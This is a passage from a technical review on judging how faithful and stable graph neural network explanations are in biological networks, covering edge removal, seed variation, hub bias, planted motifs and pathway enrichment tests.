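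A perfect score is not always desirable either. Azzolin and colleagues consider models that can distinguish any two different neighbourhoods, as GIN aims to do. They prove that an explanation of such a model must include everything that could reach the prediction if it is to pass every possible test of sufficiency and necessity. For a three-layer model of a dense interactome, that could be most of the network, whatever the model had learned. A useful explanation has to give up some faithfulness to stay small, and EST, the stricter sufficiency test described earlier, doesn't remove that trade-off.

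### Which removal resembles a blocked binding site?

Di Mauro and colleagues say the right operation depends on whether the question is about the relation itself or about the message it carries. They don't discuss what either corresponds to in a cell, so what follows is inference.

Suppose a mutation changes the surface of protein A so that it can no longer bind protein T. Both proteins are still present, and T's other partners can bind it as before. Message suppression seems to match this mutation more closely than structural deletion does, because it silences one interaction and leaves the weights of the others alone. Structural deletion would give T's other partners more weight only because the database now lists fewer partners for T.

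If A had been competing with protein B for the same site on T, however, B could now bind more often, and an increase in B's coefficient would match the direction of that change. The size of the increase would still be arbitrary, because a GCN sets it from the number of recorded partners, whereas the real change depends on how much of each protein the cell contains and how tightly they bind. A drug that covers the site on T blocks both A and B, so the test should remove both edges at once.

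Structural deletion is better suited to showing what the model would have predicted if the database had never listed an interaction, which is useful when the evidence for the interaction is weak. The closest equivalent of a gene knockout is deleting the gene's node and all its edges.

The direction of an edge also matters. Binding involves both proteins, so it makes sense to remove the edges in both directions. An edge from a transcription factor to its target represents a one-way effect, and a model may also have the reverse edge only because someone made the graph undirected.

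Setting a message to zero may also fail to remove its signal, because in a trained model zero may resemble the message from a gene with unusually low expression. GraphMask's learned baseline is one attempt at a more neutral replacement, but it doesn't necessarily represent a cell in which the interaction is blocked.

Running both operations on a single trained model takes little compute. If the results differ, researchers should report which operation they used and why; otherwise the choice hardly matters for that explanation. But neither operation changes the node features. In a patient network, those features are often expression levels measured while the interaction was working, and blocking the interaction in a real cell could change the expression of many downstream genes.

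## Variation between runs and bias from network structure

Removal tests assess one explanation of one trained model. If researchers restart the explainer, retrain the model or switch to another version of the interaction network, the salient edges may change even if the predictions stay about as accurate. These changes have different causes, so researchers who call their explanations "stable" need to specify what they varied.

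### Restarting the explainer on the same model

GNNExplainer starts from random mask values, so it can return different edges for the same prediction by the same frozen model. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, measured this with the Jaccard similarity, the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either set. They kept ten edges per explanation, ran each explainer from three random seeds on the same GCN, and summarised GNNExplainer's similarity as about 0.5. Two sets of ten edges with that similarity share six or seven. The results varied widely between datasets:

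| Dataset | Average edges per graph | Same model, explainer restarted | Different GNN architecture | Ten edges chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-B (film collaborations) | 97 | 0.18–0.19 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Proteins (protein structures) | 73 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 32 | 0.44 | 0.37–0.39 | 0.18 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 31 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.19 |
| Mutag (molecules) | 20 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.34 |
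| AIDS (molecules) | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the average graph sizes. Two random choices of ten bonds out of 16 would have a similarity of about 0.45, so the 0.80 for the AIDS molecules is less than twice the chance level. The 0.28 for protein structures is lower, but it is almost four times the chance level.

Explanations from different seeds preserved the predictions about equally well, so Kosan and colleagues conclude that several explanations of similar quality exist. The pair of interchangeable edges described earlier is the simplest example. Kosan and colleagues also found that a GNN retrained without the explanation edges could often predict about as well as the original.

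A newer test found even less agreement. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) ran GNNExplainer five times and measured the share of explanation edges that differed between two runs. This share was 37% for synthetic graphs containing a house-shaped motif, 73% for molecules with benzene rings and 77% for another set of molecules. For edge sets of equal size, a changed share $c$ corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of $(1-c)/(1+c)$, so the similarities were 0.46, 0.16 and 0.13, respectively.

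The results for the molecules are close to chance. A benzene explanation contained six edges, and the molecules have about 22 bonds on average, so two random choices would differ in about 73% of their edges. The explanations also matched only 27.6% of the known relevant edges, about the same as random choices would. The paper lists 20 optimisation steps for its explainers. If GNNExplainer also used that setting, each mask parameter would have moved by only about 0.2, less than the typical spread of its random starting values in graphs of this size (0.31), and the test would mostly have compared those starting values.

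By another measure, GNNExplainer is almost perfectly stable. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, scaled each run's edge scores to a vector of length 1, written $\hat s$, and defined stability as

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat s_1 - \hat s_2 \rVert$$

GNNExplainer's stability scores were between 0.96 and 0.99, but this measure compares whole vectors, and small differences that reorder the edges hardly affect it. If every mask value were 0.5 plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, two masks would have a stability of about 0.96, even though their rankings would be unrelated. Someone who plans to draw the top ten edges should therefore compare top-ten sets.

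Gradient methods gave the same result on every run, for a stability of 1.00. Repeating them is therefore unnecessary, but the result can still be wrong. Nerini and colleagues also measured how often removing edges in ranked order damaged the prediction more than removing them in random order. A score of 0.5 is roughly chance level. Integrated gradients scored 0.84 to 1.00, while plain gradients, which are just as repeatable, scored 0.57 to 0.68. GNNExplainer scored 0.48 to 0.60.

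### Retraining the model

A retrained model has different parameters and may rely on different edges, so even a perfect explainer could produce a different explanation. Measuring this effect requires an explainer that varies little between runs. When Kosan and colleagues replaced the GCN with one of three other architectures, GNNExplainer's explanations changed hardly more than they did after a restart. The variation between restarts could hide a real difference in which edges the architectures rely on. RCExplainer, the method from *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, is much more repeatable. On the protein structures, the similarity of its explanations was 0.85 to 0.91 between restarts but 0.37 to 0.42 between architectures, so changing the model clearly affected the explanations there.

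*GRAFT* (2026) presents a method that ranks input features instead of edges, and measured agreement between GNNs of the same architecture trained from different seeds. The Jaccard similarity ranged from 0.11 for a GAT on one dataset to 1.00 for a GIN on another. A baseline that picks the most frequent features also scored 1.00, because it ignores the model.

The most thorough retraining experiments in biology used visible neural networks, in which each hidden node stands for a gene or pathway and connections exist only where a database records a relationship. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 papers on these networks. Most of them, including those described below, are not message-passing GNNs. A GNN takes the graph as input and applies the same parameters across its edges, whereas in a visible network the graph is the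 architecture and each connection has its own learned weight. Importance scores in visible networks are also usually assigned to nodes rather than edges. The problems found in these experiments could also affect GNNs, but the experiments don't show how large the effects would be.

In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) tested P-NET, which uses mutations and copy-number changes to predict whether a patient's prostate cancer has metastasised. P-NET has 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways in six layers. Its developers trained it on data from 1,013 patients and based their interpretation on a single random seed. Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained it 50 times, changing only the seeds.

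The new networks predicted about as well as the original. Many nodes kept similar importance scores, but a substantial number didn't. In the fifth and sixth layers, the original network's top node ranked second across the retrained networks. A second model, DTox, which predicts toxicity, was far less stable. The correlation between the importance scores of two retrained networks ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so some pairs gave almost opposite interpretations. Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 published models and found that only one had been trained in replicates.

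An earlier experiment shows how redundancy causes such variation. Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, simulated a network in which two hidden nodes carried the same information. Across repeated training runs, the nodes' importance scores had a correlation of −0.79, because a network that relied more on one node relied less on the other. They then used dropout, which sets randomly chosen nodes to zero at each training step, so the network can't depend on either node alone. This raised the correlation to 0.99.

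Dropout also helped in their model of T cell receptor signalling, a knowledge-primed neural network (KPNN) that predicts from gene expression whether a T cell has been stimulated. With 10% dropout, the median correlation between the importance scores of retrained networks rose from 0.74 to 0.91, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.984 to 0.982. However, dropout stabilises the explanation by producing a model that uses both sources of information, so it can't stabilise the explanation of a model that has already been trained.

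Esser-Skala and Fortelny recommend averaging the scores of retrained networks. Tai and colleagues found that a simple ensemble reduces the inconsistency that redundant edges cause in self-explainable GNNs. An average is better suited to finding predictive interactions than to explaining one model. If two edges are interchangeable, and half of the models use one while half use the other, both edges get an average score of about 0.5, which doesn't describe any of the models.

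### Changing the input network

Interaction databases add and remove edges with each release, and researchers choose different databases and confidence cut-offs. Adding random edges to the input graphs affected every explainer that Kosan and colleagues tested. GNNExplainer was less stable than explainers that share parameters across predictions, and stability was worst on the dense IMDB-B graphs. GNNExplainer's restarts also agreed least on IMDB-B, so part of its instability there may be ordinary variation between restarts. Deliberately chosen changes can do more damage than random ones. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, found that altering very few edges can replace much of an explanation while the model's prediction stays correct.

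Fortelny and Bock randomly rewired their T cell network while preserving its overall structure. The rewired networks generally predicted less accurately, so the biological wiring did help prediction. The importance scores from the rewired networks differed from each other as much as they differed from those of the original network.

Switching databases is a more realistic change, but Selby and colleagues note that little work compares visible networks built from Reactome, KEGG and the Gene Ontology. These sources differ in which genes they cover and how much their pathways overlap. One easy test for a GNN would be to train it on two releases of the same database and compare the rankings of edges that appear in both. Comparing only shared edges keeps interactions added in the newer release from counting as instability.

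### Importance that comes from the wiring

Stable importance scores can still reflect little about the disease, because some of the importance comes from a node's position in the network. Fortelny and Bock measured this effect with control inputs, artificial data in which every input predicts the outcome equally well, so any differences in importance must come from the network's structure.

In one simulation by Fortelny and Bock, node A was connected to two nodes in the layer below and node B to eight. With control inputs, B scored higher even though its inputs were no more informative than A's. The researchers then trained the network on data in which both of A's lower nodes were predictive but only a minority of B's were. The importance scores still reflected both the data and the wiring. Comparing them with the control scores gave "differential" weights, which showed that A was more important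 than expected from its position.

In the T cell model, before this correction, known regulators of T cell signalling ranked about as highly in the rewired networks as in the original. Random rewiring had not removed all of the biological structure, so highly connected regulators could keep their advantage. Their high uncorrected ranks were therefore weak evidence that the expression data supported their importance. After the correction, the original network was among those with the strongest enrichment for known regulators.

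Esser-Skala and Fortelny applied two controls to P-NET and trained 51 networks for each. The first used inputs that all predicted metastasis perfectly. The second kept the real patient data but shuffled the diagnoses, so accuracy on new patients was no better than chance. In both cases, some nodes consistently received higher importance scores than others across the retrained networks. Consistent scores across retrained networks therefore don't show that the scores reflect the disease.

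The importance scores from shuffled diagnoses had a correlation of 0.48 with the real scores, compared with 0.25 for the scores from perfectly predictive inputs. One likely reason is that shuffling preserves how often each gene is mutated. A network that memorises random labels needs inputs that vary between patients, so a frequently mutated gene can become important without any link to metastasis. The shuffled control therefore likely reflects mutation frequency as well as the wiring.

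Importance was strongly correlated with reachability (the number of nodes from which information can reach a given node) and betweenness (which depends on how many shortest paths run through the node), both in the original P-NET and with shuffled diagnoses. The correlation with degree, a node's number of direct connections, was weaker, but P-NET already adjusts its scores for degree, which may explain some of the difference. That adjustment clearly wasn't enough to remove the influence of a node's wider position in the network.

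To correct the scores, Esser-Skala and Fortelny gave the real and shuffled results the same distribution, averaged each node's scores across networks, and subtracted the shuffled average from the real one. The corrected score was strongly positive for AR, the gene for the androgen receptor and a major drug target in prostate cancer, and negative for TP53. Because the two sets of scores have the same distribution, the differences add up to zero. A negative score means that TP53 ranked lower relative to other genes than it did with shuffled diagnoses, so TP53 may still play a part in metastasis.

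They also trained P-NET separately on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer. The correlations between scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. Esser-Skala and Fortelny attribute this drop to the removal of bias, which probably explains much of it. But subtracting the control could also remove signal from biology that the cancers share, so a lower correlation doesn't by itself show that the corrected scores are more accurate.

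### Study bias and important hubs

Well-studied proteins have more recorded partners partly because researchers have tested them more often. Blumenthal and colleagues showed in a simulation that false positives from such tests can be enough to create hubs. Text-mined databases add edges when papers mention a well-studied protein alongside many others.

Proteins with many edges, called hubs, are more likely to appear in the selected subnetwork even when the edges are ranked at random. Suppose a network has 10,000 edges and a researcher keeps 100 at random. A protein with 200 edges will appear in the subnetwork about 87% of the time, while a protein with four edges will appear about 4% of the time. The model can also affect how often hubs appear, sometimes in the opposite direction, because GCN coefficients and attention weights both tend to be smaller at hubs.

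Study bias also affects the labels. Researchers are more likely to find a disease link for a gene, or a new use for a drug, if they have already studied it closely. A model can then predict the recorded label from the number of edges a node has. *KG-bench* (Wei, Sasi and colleagues, 2026) examined this with GNNs that predict which drugs treat which diseases, using a graph of 13,004 nodes. The nodes in known drug–disease pairs had 58.2 edges on average, compared with 14.7 for randomly chosen pairs. A GCN given the graph without node features reached an AUC of 0.83, and its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with degree.

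Degree can't be the whole explanation, though. Wei and colleagues also shuffled the training links between drugs and diseases while preserving each node's number of links, and the AUC of a GCN with node features fell to 0.50. A model that relied only on degree should have kept some of its accuracy.

In a different, attention-based model, they found almost no correlation (0.044) between a node's degree and its GNNExplainer importance. That model still tended to recommend well-connected drugs, in some cases for over 2,000 diseases. Importance weights within an explanation can therefore show little bias towards hubs even when the model's predictions are biased towards them, so checking only the weights would miss this bias.

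Some hubs are important. A protein that takes part in many processes, such as p53, can cause widespread damage when it fails, and correcting for network position can hide such proteins. In Fortelny and Bock's T cell model, the kinase ZAP70 received the highest possible weight with both real data and control inputs because it sits at the top of the network. The correction therefore excluded it from the selected regulators, although ZAP70 is essential to T cell receptor signalling.

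A protein that scores well above its own control is more important to the model than its position alone would explain. If its score matches the control, it could be a real hub or one created by study bias. A network from a systematic screen, which tests all protein pairs equally often, can help distinguish the two. If the protein still has many partners and high importance in that network, study bias is a less likely explanation. If it loses both, study bias is more likely, but the screen may also have missed real interactions.

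Another test is to randomly remove edges from heavily studied proteins until degree no longer rises with the number of publications, then retrain the model several times. This will also remove some real interactions, so a drop in importance wouldn't prove bias, but a hub that remains important has passed a demanding test. Neither test would establish that the protein causes the disease.

### Reporting stability across seeds

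A study that varies both the model and the explainer should keep the two sources of variation separate. Suppose an edge's score has a standard deviation of $\sigma_m$ between trained models and $\sigma_r$ between restarts on the same model. With $M$ models and $R$ restarts for each, the standard error of the average score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_m^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{MR}}$$

If $\sigma_m = 0.10$ and $\sigma_r = 0.20$, then 25 restarts on a single model give a standard error of 0.11. Five restarts on each of five models take the same number of explainer runs but reduce the standard error to 0.06. More restarts on one model cannot bring the standard error below 0.10, because they don't show how results vary between models.

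Di Mauro and colleagues used such a design for GNNExplainer, with five restarts per graph and 40 trained models for each combination of dataset and architecture. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole training seeds, so that many graphs explained with the same model didn't count as independent evidence. Wei and colleagues instead resampled drug–disease pairs. Their interval for the average importance of drug nodes within two steps runs from 0.384 to 0.384. This is precise for that model but doesn't show how much the result would change after retraining.

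*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) notes that a standard deviation estimated from three seeds gives only an order of magnitude. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times it. With ten seeds, it runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

Rankings are often easier to combine than raw scores, because mask values from different models may not be on the same scale. In this invented example, five trained models rank five edges, after averaging over restarts, and the researcher keeps the top two edges from each model:

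| Edge | Ranks in the five models | Average rank | Times in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 3, 2 | 2.2 | 4 |
| B | 1, 5, 1, 5, 1 | 2.6 | 3 |
| C | 5, 1, 5, 1, 5 | 3.4 | 2 |
| D | 3, 3, 4, 2, 3 | 3.0 | 1 |
| E | 4, 4, 3, 4, 4 | 3.8 | 0 |

The models' top-two sets have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.30 for random choices. Edge A is the most consistent, although no model ranks it first. D has a better average rank than C, even though two models rank C first and none ranks D first.

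A paper should also publish the individual ranks, as B and C show. Every model ranks one of them first and the other last, which suggests that they are interchangeable. A three-of-five rule would keep B and discard C largely by chance. If removing them separately and together confirms that they carry the same information, the paper should report them as a pair.

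## Comparing salient edges with planted and known biology

Edges that rank highly in every retrained model may still have little to do with biology, so researchers also compare explanations with an outside reference. In synthetic data, they can plant a signal that determines the label and check whether the explainer finds it, although the model may have learned to predict the label some other way. With real data, they can look up the salient edges or their genes in curated databases of known biology. These databases are incomplete and favour well-studied genes, and their contents have no connection with what the model learned.

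### Planted signals

The usual planted signal is a motif, such as a "house" made of a square with a triangle on top. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, built a generator called ShapeGGen that joins many small graphs, each containing a motif, into one large graph. In the standard version, a node's class depends on whether one or two motifs touch its immediate neighbourhood. The correct explanation consists of the motif nodes and every edge whose ends each belong to a motif or are the node being explained. This includes edges that only connect two motifs.

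Agarwal and colleagues warn that such an answer key can mislead. Several patterns may predict the label while the model uses only one, or the model may predict poorly and rely on something else. In some older datasets, even a random edge often matches the answer. They designed ShapeGGen to avoid these problems, but it gives the nodes features that correlate with the class (4 of the 11 features in the standard version). A model could therefore rely partly on these features and less on the motifs.

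High accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses the whole planted pattern. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle inside the house motif was often enough for the correct prediction. If a model used only the triangle, an explainer that highlighted only the triangle would be faithful but would lose marks for missing the rest of the house. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) examined a GNN that recognised planted motifs with 99.6% accuracy. One motif was a group of four fully connected nodes, and the model also predicted it for six of seven other shapes. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a model may also choose a class because there is no evidence for the alternative. If a model classifies a patient as healthy because no disease pattern is present, there may be no particular edges to highlight.

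Sloneker and colleagues tested BetaExplainer on a simulated gene network, which is closer to biology and has a ground truth made up of edges. GNNExplainer's best explanation contained only two edges, and a third method, SubgraphX, returned none. All three methods had similar accuracy, because most candidate edges were false and leaving out a false edge counts as correct. If 50 of 1,000 candidate edges are true, an empty explanation is 95% accurate. BetaExplainer had the best F1 score, which ignores correctly rejected edges.

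When Sloneker and colleagues stopped penalising the explainers for true edges that weren't in the input graph, the scores rose sharply. They also noticed that faithfulness to the model could conflict with accuracy, because a model trained on a graph of correlated genes may depend on edges that aren't in the simulated regulatory network. And because the model predicted cell type, a real regulatory edge that works the same way in both types may not help it to distinguish them.

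### Four patterns and four explainers

Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, compared four explainers on planted patterns and then on breast cancer data. In the synthetic graphs, each node has one value, which stands for a gene's expression. Most values are random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the label determines whether the planted values are high or low:

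- The "needle" is a single decisive node among 8.
- The "hub" is a central node and its direct neighbours in a graph of 10. The centre shifts by 0.8 and the neighbours by 2.0, since a regulator may change less than the genes it controls.
- The "pathway" is a connected group of 5 nodes among 12, and the label depends on their average value.
- The "cascade" is a chain of 5 nodes among 12, with a signal that grows from one end to the other.

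They trained a three-layer GNN on 300 graphs for each pattern, and it reached perfect test accuracy every time. The explainers were plain gradients (often called saliency), integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and layer-wise relevance propagation. The last of these starts with the score of the predicted class and passes it back through the model, dividing it at each layer in proportion to what each input contributed. Higgins and colleagues measured the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that landed on the planted nodes. The last column below is the share that a method would get by scoring all nodes equally:

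| Pattern | Saliency | Integrated gradients | Relevance propagation | GNNExplainer | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Hub | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.68 | depends on the hub's degree |
| Pathway | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Cascade | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

For the pathway, integrated gradients and relevance propagation put about 0.72 of their attribution on the right nodes. GNNExplainer put 0.50 there, not far above the 0.42 that equal scores would give. Higgins and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients and relevance propagation are better at recovering signals spread over many genes. They suggest that GNNExplainer finds a subset that is enough to preserve the prediction.

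The share of attribution exaggerates the difference, though. GNNExplainer ranked a planted node first in every hub and pathway graph. Higgins and colleagues ran it for 100 steps. If they also kept the default learning rate, mask values would stay between about 0.27 and 0.73, so even a mask that perfectly separated the 5 pathway nodes from the other 7 could give them a share of at most about 0.66. The limit for the needle would be 0.28.

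The design also helps the two leading methods. Both multiply by the input value (for integrated gradients, this holds with the common baseline of zero), and the planted nodes have the largest values. If the planted values in a pathway graph are 1 and the rest are noise, scoring each node by the size of its value, without using the model at all, would put about 0.75 of the total score on the planted nodes. That is slightly more than either leading method achieved. A fairer test would include background nodes with large values unrelated to the label.

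These models can also reach perfect accuracy without using the graph's edges. In the hub graphs, the planted values all rise or fall together, so the average value across all nodes would nearly always reveal the class. The same is probably true of the pathway graphs. The planted nodes are therefore a reasonable standard for judging node scores, but the benchmark has no such standard for edge scores.

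### Known cancer genes in a breast cancer model

In the second part of the study, Higgins and colleagues trained a GNN to distinguish 1,109 breast tumour samples from 113 samples of normal tissue. The input was gene expression on a STRING network limited to the 100,000 edges with the strongest experimental support. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7% on the validation data. They ran all four explainers on this frozen model.

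They then looked at four well-known cancer genes, TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC. For each, they divided the average attribution of the gene and its direct neighbours by the average elsewhere, so a ratio above 1 means that attribution concentrates around the gene. They also calculated the AUC for ranking neighbourhood genes above all others:

| Explainer | Enrichment ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4.4–11.2 | 0.26–0.29 |
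| Saliency | 2.0–2.8 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.6–2.9 | 0.37–0.39 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.13–0.27 | 0.35–0.36 |

Integrated gradients had by far the highest enrichment but also the lowest AUC, well below the chance level of 0.5. This can happen when a few neighbours have very high scores. Suppose one of ten neighbourhood genes scores 100, the other nine score 0, and every gene outside the neighbourhood scores 1. The enrichment ratio is 10, but the AUC is only 0.1. Integrated gradients therefore highlighted a few genes near each cancer gene, while most of the neighbourhood scored lower than the rest of the network. Its 50 highest-scoring genes included 24 from MYC's neighbourhood, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

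GNNExplainer's ratios below 0.3 mean that genes around the four cancer genes received less than a third of the average score elsewhere. Even if these scores miss known biology, they may still explain the model correctly. Tumours differ from normal tissue in the expression of many genes, so a classifier can easily do without these four and their neighbours. TP53 and BRCA1 also contribute to cancer largely through mutations, which expression data don't record directly. Removing the neighbourhoods from the input and rerunning the model would show whether the model needs them.

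Integrated gradients gave a score of 0 to each of the four cancer genes and its highest average scores to their direct neighbours. Higgins and colleagues call this an "eye-of-the-storm" pattern and propose it as a signature of disease hubs. However, the four genes may simply have had no expression values in the model's input, for instance because their identifiers failed to match. An average of exactly 0 over so many samples is odd, and integrated gradients, like any method that multiplies by the input, returns 0 for a gene whose input is 0. Relevance propagation and GNNExplainer also gave BRCA1 a 0, whereas saliency, which doesn't multiply by the input, gave TP53 and ESR1 some of its higher scores. Looking up the input values for the four genes would show whether they were missing.

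Higgins and colleagues used the pattern to build a hub score, which is the average attribution within one and two steps of a protein divided by the average at three or more steps. With integrated gradients, this score ranked ESR1 20th, MYC 27th, TP53 79th and BRCA1 900th among about 11,000 proteins. A weighted combination of explainers moved TP53 to 5th and BRCA1 to 149th, but ESR1 fell to 70th and MYC to 151st. Tuning the weights brought BRCA1 to 72nd and MYC to 54th. However, the researchers designed the score after seeing the pattern around these four genes, then judged it by how the same four ranked. Other known breast cancer genes would be a more independent test.

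The hub score from integrated gradients also depended on degree. A linear model predicting the score from the logarithm of a protein's degree had an $R^2$ of 0.196, and the rank correlation between degree and score was 0.72. For the combined scores, $R^2$ was 0.023. Higgins and colleagues present this as a large reduction in bias, but the rank correlations were 0.69 without tuning and 0.79 with it, so well-connected proteins still tended to rank highly. The low $R^2$ probably reflects a few extreme values. For example, TP53's untuned score was 983, while BRCA1's was 28. Selecting the top 100 proteins uses only their ranks, so the rank correlation is more relevant.

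### From node scores to edge scores

All of these results concern nodes, and a high node score doesn't mean that the node's edges are important. Two genes can each influence the prediction through their own expression even if removing the edge between them changes nothing. Averaging the two genes' scores would still give that edge a high score, and it would raise the score of every edge at a high-scoring hub. The degree dependence that Higgins and colleagues measured may therefore not hold for edge masks and has to be tested on them separately.

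GNNExplainer's tendency to return a sufficient subset does carry over. In the star-shaped graphs of Schlichtkrull and colleagues, it missed most of the relevant edges, while integrated gradients found nearly all. Good results for nodes may overstate how well explainers do on edges, since Agarwal and colleagues found node masks more reliable than edge masks in their comparison of eight explainers.

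### What pathway enrichment tests

Researchers who have a list of salient edges often take the genes at their ends and test them for pathway enrichment, which means asking whether a known pathway or function is overrepresented. Suppose the background contains $N$ genes, $K$ of them belong to the pathway, and the explanation contains $n$ genes, of which $k$ belong to the pathway. The p-value is the probability of drawing at least $k$ pathway genes at random:

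$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{x=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The enrichment formula doesn't include edges, so two explanations with the same genes but completely different interactions get the same p-value. Enrichment therefore can't support a claim about a particular interaction.

The result of an enrichment test also depends on the background gene set. Imagine a graph of 100 genes from one signalling pathway, 60 of which have an annotation shared by only 400 of the 20,000 genes in the genome. Ten genes picked at random from the graph will include about six with the annotation. If the ten were drawn from the whole genome, the chance of getting at least six would be about one in 80 million. But the explainer could choose only from the 100 genes in the graph, where six is the expected number, so the tiny p-value shows only that the graph came from a signalling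 pathway.

Higgins and colleagues tested each explainer's top 100 genes by hub score in the breast cancer model against the Reactome pathway database, and the results differed considerably between explainers. The enriched pathways mostly concerned protein synthesis for integrated gradients, signalling between neurons for saliency, and the breakdown of foreign chemicals for relevance propagation. GNNExplainer's genes showed little consistent enrichment. The top genes by combined score were enriched for immune signalling and growth-factor pathways such as ERBB2, a well-known driver of some breast cancers.

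Higgins and colleagues prefer the combined scores because these pathways fit breast cancer better, which is an argument from plausibility. But the model may distinguish tumours by their protein synthesis, in which case an explanation that highlights protein synthesis is more faithful, even if it is less interesting. GNNExplainer's objective has no term for biological plausibility, as Allemailem and colleagues note, and gradient methods don't account for it either, so an implausible result doesn't mean that the explainer has malfunctioned. If researchers choose an explainer because its pathways look right, they can't also use those pathways as evidence that the model has learned the disease mechanism. Higgins and colleagues do treat their hubs as hypotheses and ask for degree-matched controls and independent validation.

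In *Targeted Pathway Inference for Biological Knowledge Bases via Graph Learning and Explanation*, Kotoge, Yang and colleagues (2026) made enrichment part of a numerical benchmark. Their method, ExPath, sorts 301 human networks from KEGG, averaging 32 nodes and 42 edges, into four classes: disease, metabolism, molecular and cellular processes, and organismal systems. A language model computes each protein's features from its amino-acid sequence. The classifier, PathMamba, combines a GIN with a component that reads random paths through the network. It reached 74.4% accuracy with the sequence features and 44.0% without them. The explainer, PathExplainer, then fits a mask restricted to sampled paths.

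They tested the resulting subgraphs against the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, and counted the enriched functions. They also calculated a contribution score, the number of enriched functions per gene among the 30% of genes with the highest weights:

| Classifier and explainer | Enriched functions | Contribution score | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMamba with PathExplainer (ExPath) | 14.77 | 0.84 | 0.036 |
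| PathMamba with GNNExplainer | 11.89 | 0.73 | 0.036 |
| GPS with PathExplainer | 8.26 | 0.43 | 0.037 |
| GPS with GNNExplainer | 8.88 | 0.22 | 0.039 |
| Random subgraphs | 5.29 | 0.27 | 0.045 |

The random baseline is the most useful row because random pieces of a curated pathway already have more than five enriched functions, as the background example suggests, and only the excess over that counts as evidence for the explainer. ExPath has a clear excess, but its advantage over GNNExplainer depends on the classifier. When both methods explained GPS, another graph model, GNNExplainer's subgraphs had slightly more enriched functions. The average p-values mean little. *ExPath* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the average includes only functions with p-values below 0.05, so even a useless method would score below 0.05. The number of enriched functions could also rise with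 the size of the subgraph, so comparing it is fair only between subgraphs with the same number of genes.

Kotoge and colleagues also report that ExPath preserves longer signalling chains. Its longest path had 16 steps, compared with 9 for GNNExplainer on the same classifier and 11 for random subgraphs. Since PathExplainer fits its masks along sampled paths, it should return longer chains whether or not the classifier uses them. In the T cell receptor pathway, ExPath highlighted a continuous route through the PI3K and AKT proteins, a known signalling axis, while random selection gave scattered fragments. A comparison with GNNExplainer on this pathway would have been more informative.

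ExPath uses reference protein sequences to predict which KEGG category a network belongs to, so its explanations highlight proteins and interactions that help identify that category. They don't show which interactions are active in a patient or an experiment, although Kotoge and colleagues intend the method for patient and experimental data.

Comparing edges directly with a database avoids the main weakness of enrichment, but gaps in the database affect the score. If a database contains a random quarter of all true interactions, an explanation containing only true interactions will have about 25% of its edges confirmed, and the other 75% will look like errors. The score is therefore more useful for comparing explanations of the same network than for estimating how many edges are real.

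### Attention and regulatory links in single-cell transformers

Laboratory perturbations provide a reference that doesn't depend on curators. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, tested attention in scGPT and Geneformer against both perturbation data and curated references. These models are transformers trained on millions of single cells, not GNNs that run on a biological network. Their attention weights score every pair of genes in a cell. Researchers average these scores over cells and interpret the high ones as regulatory edges.

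Kendiukhov first compared the scores with TRRUST, a curated collection of transcription factors and their targets. Geneformer's attention recovered some of these links, mainly in its later layers, with a peak AUC of 0.75 in one late layer. Protein interactions from STRING were easiest to recover in the first layer, with an AUC of 0.64. In a separate test of nine transcription factors, attention in two late layers tended to rank known targets above other genes for all nine, with average AUCs of 0.65 and 0.67.

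Part of this signal comes from properties of individual genes rather than gene pairs. In one analysis, the AUC was 0.76 for the real network and 0.69 for random networks in which each transcription factor kept its number of targets. In the leukaemia cell line K562, adjusting for the genes' expression statistics removed about 76% of the above-chance signal. In the analysis of layers, adjusting for the correlation between the two genes removed only 3%. Late-layer attention thus does more than reproduce co-expression, but in some data a gene's overall expression level and variability can account for much of the signal.

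The second test used experiments that reduced the activity of one gene at a time with CRISPR and recorded which other genes changed expression. Kendiukhov measured how well each score identified the genes that changed. In K562 cells, Geneformer's attention had an AUC of 0.70, the same as simple correlation. A gene's average expression, its variance and how often it reads as zero did much better, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.88, although they contain no information about the perturbed gene. Variance reached 0.88 while ranking genes in the same order for every perturbation.

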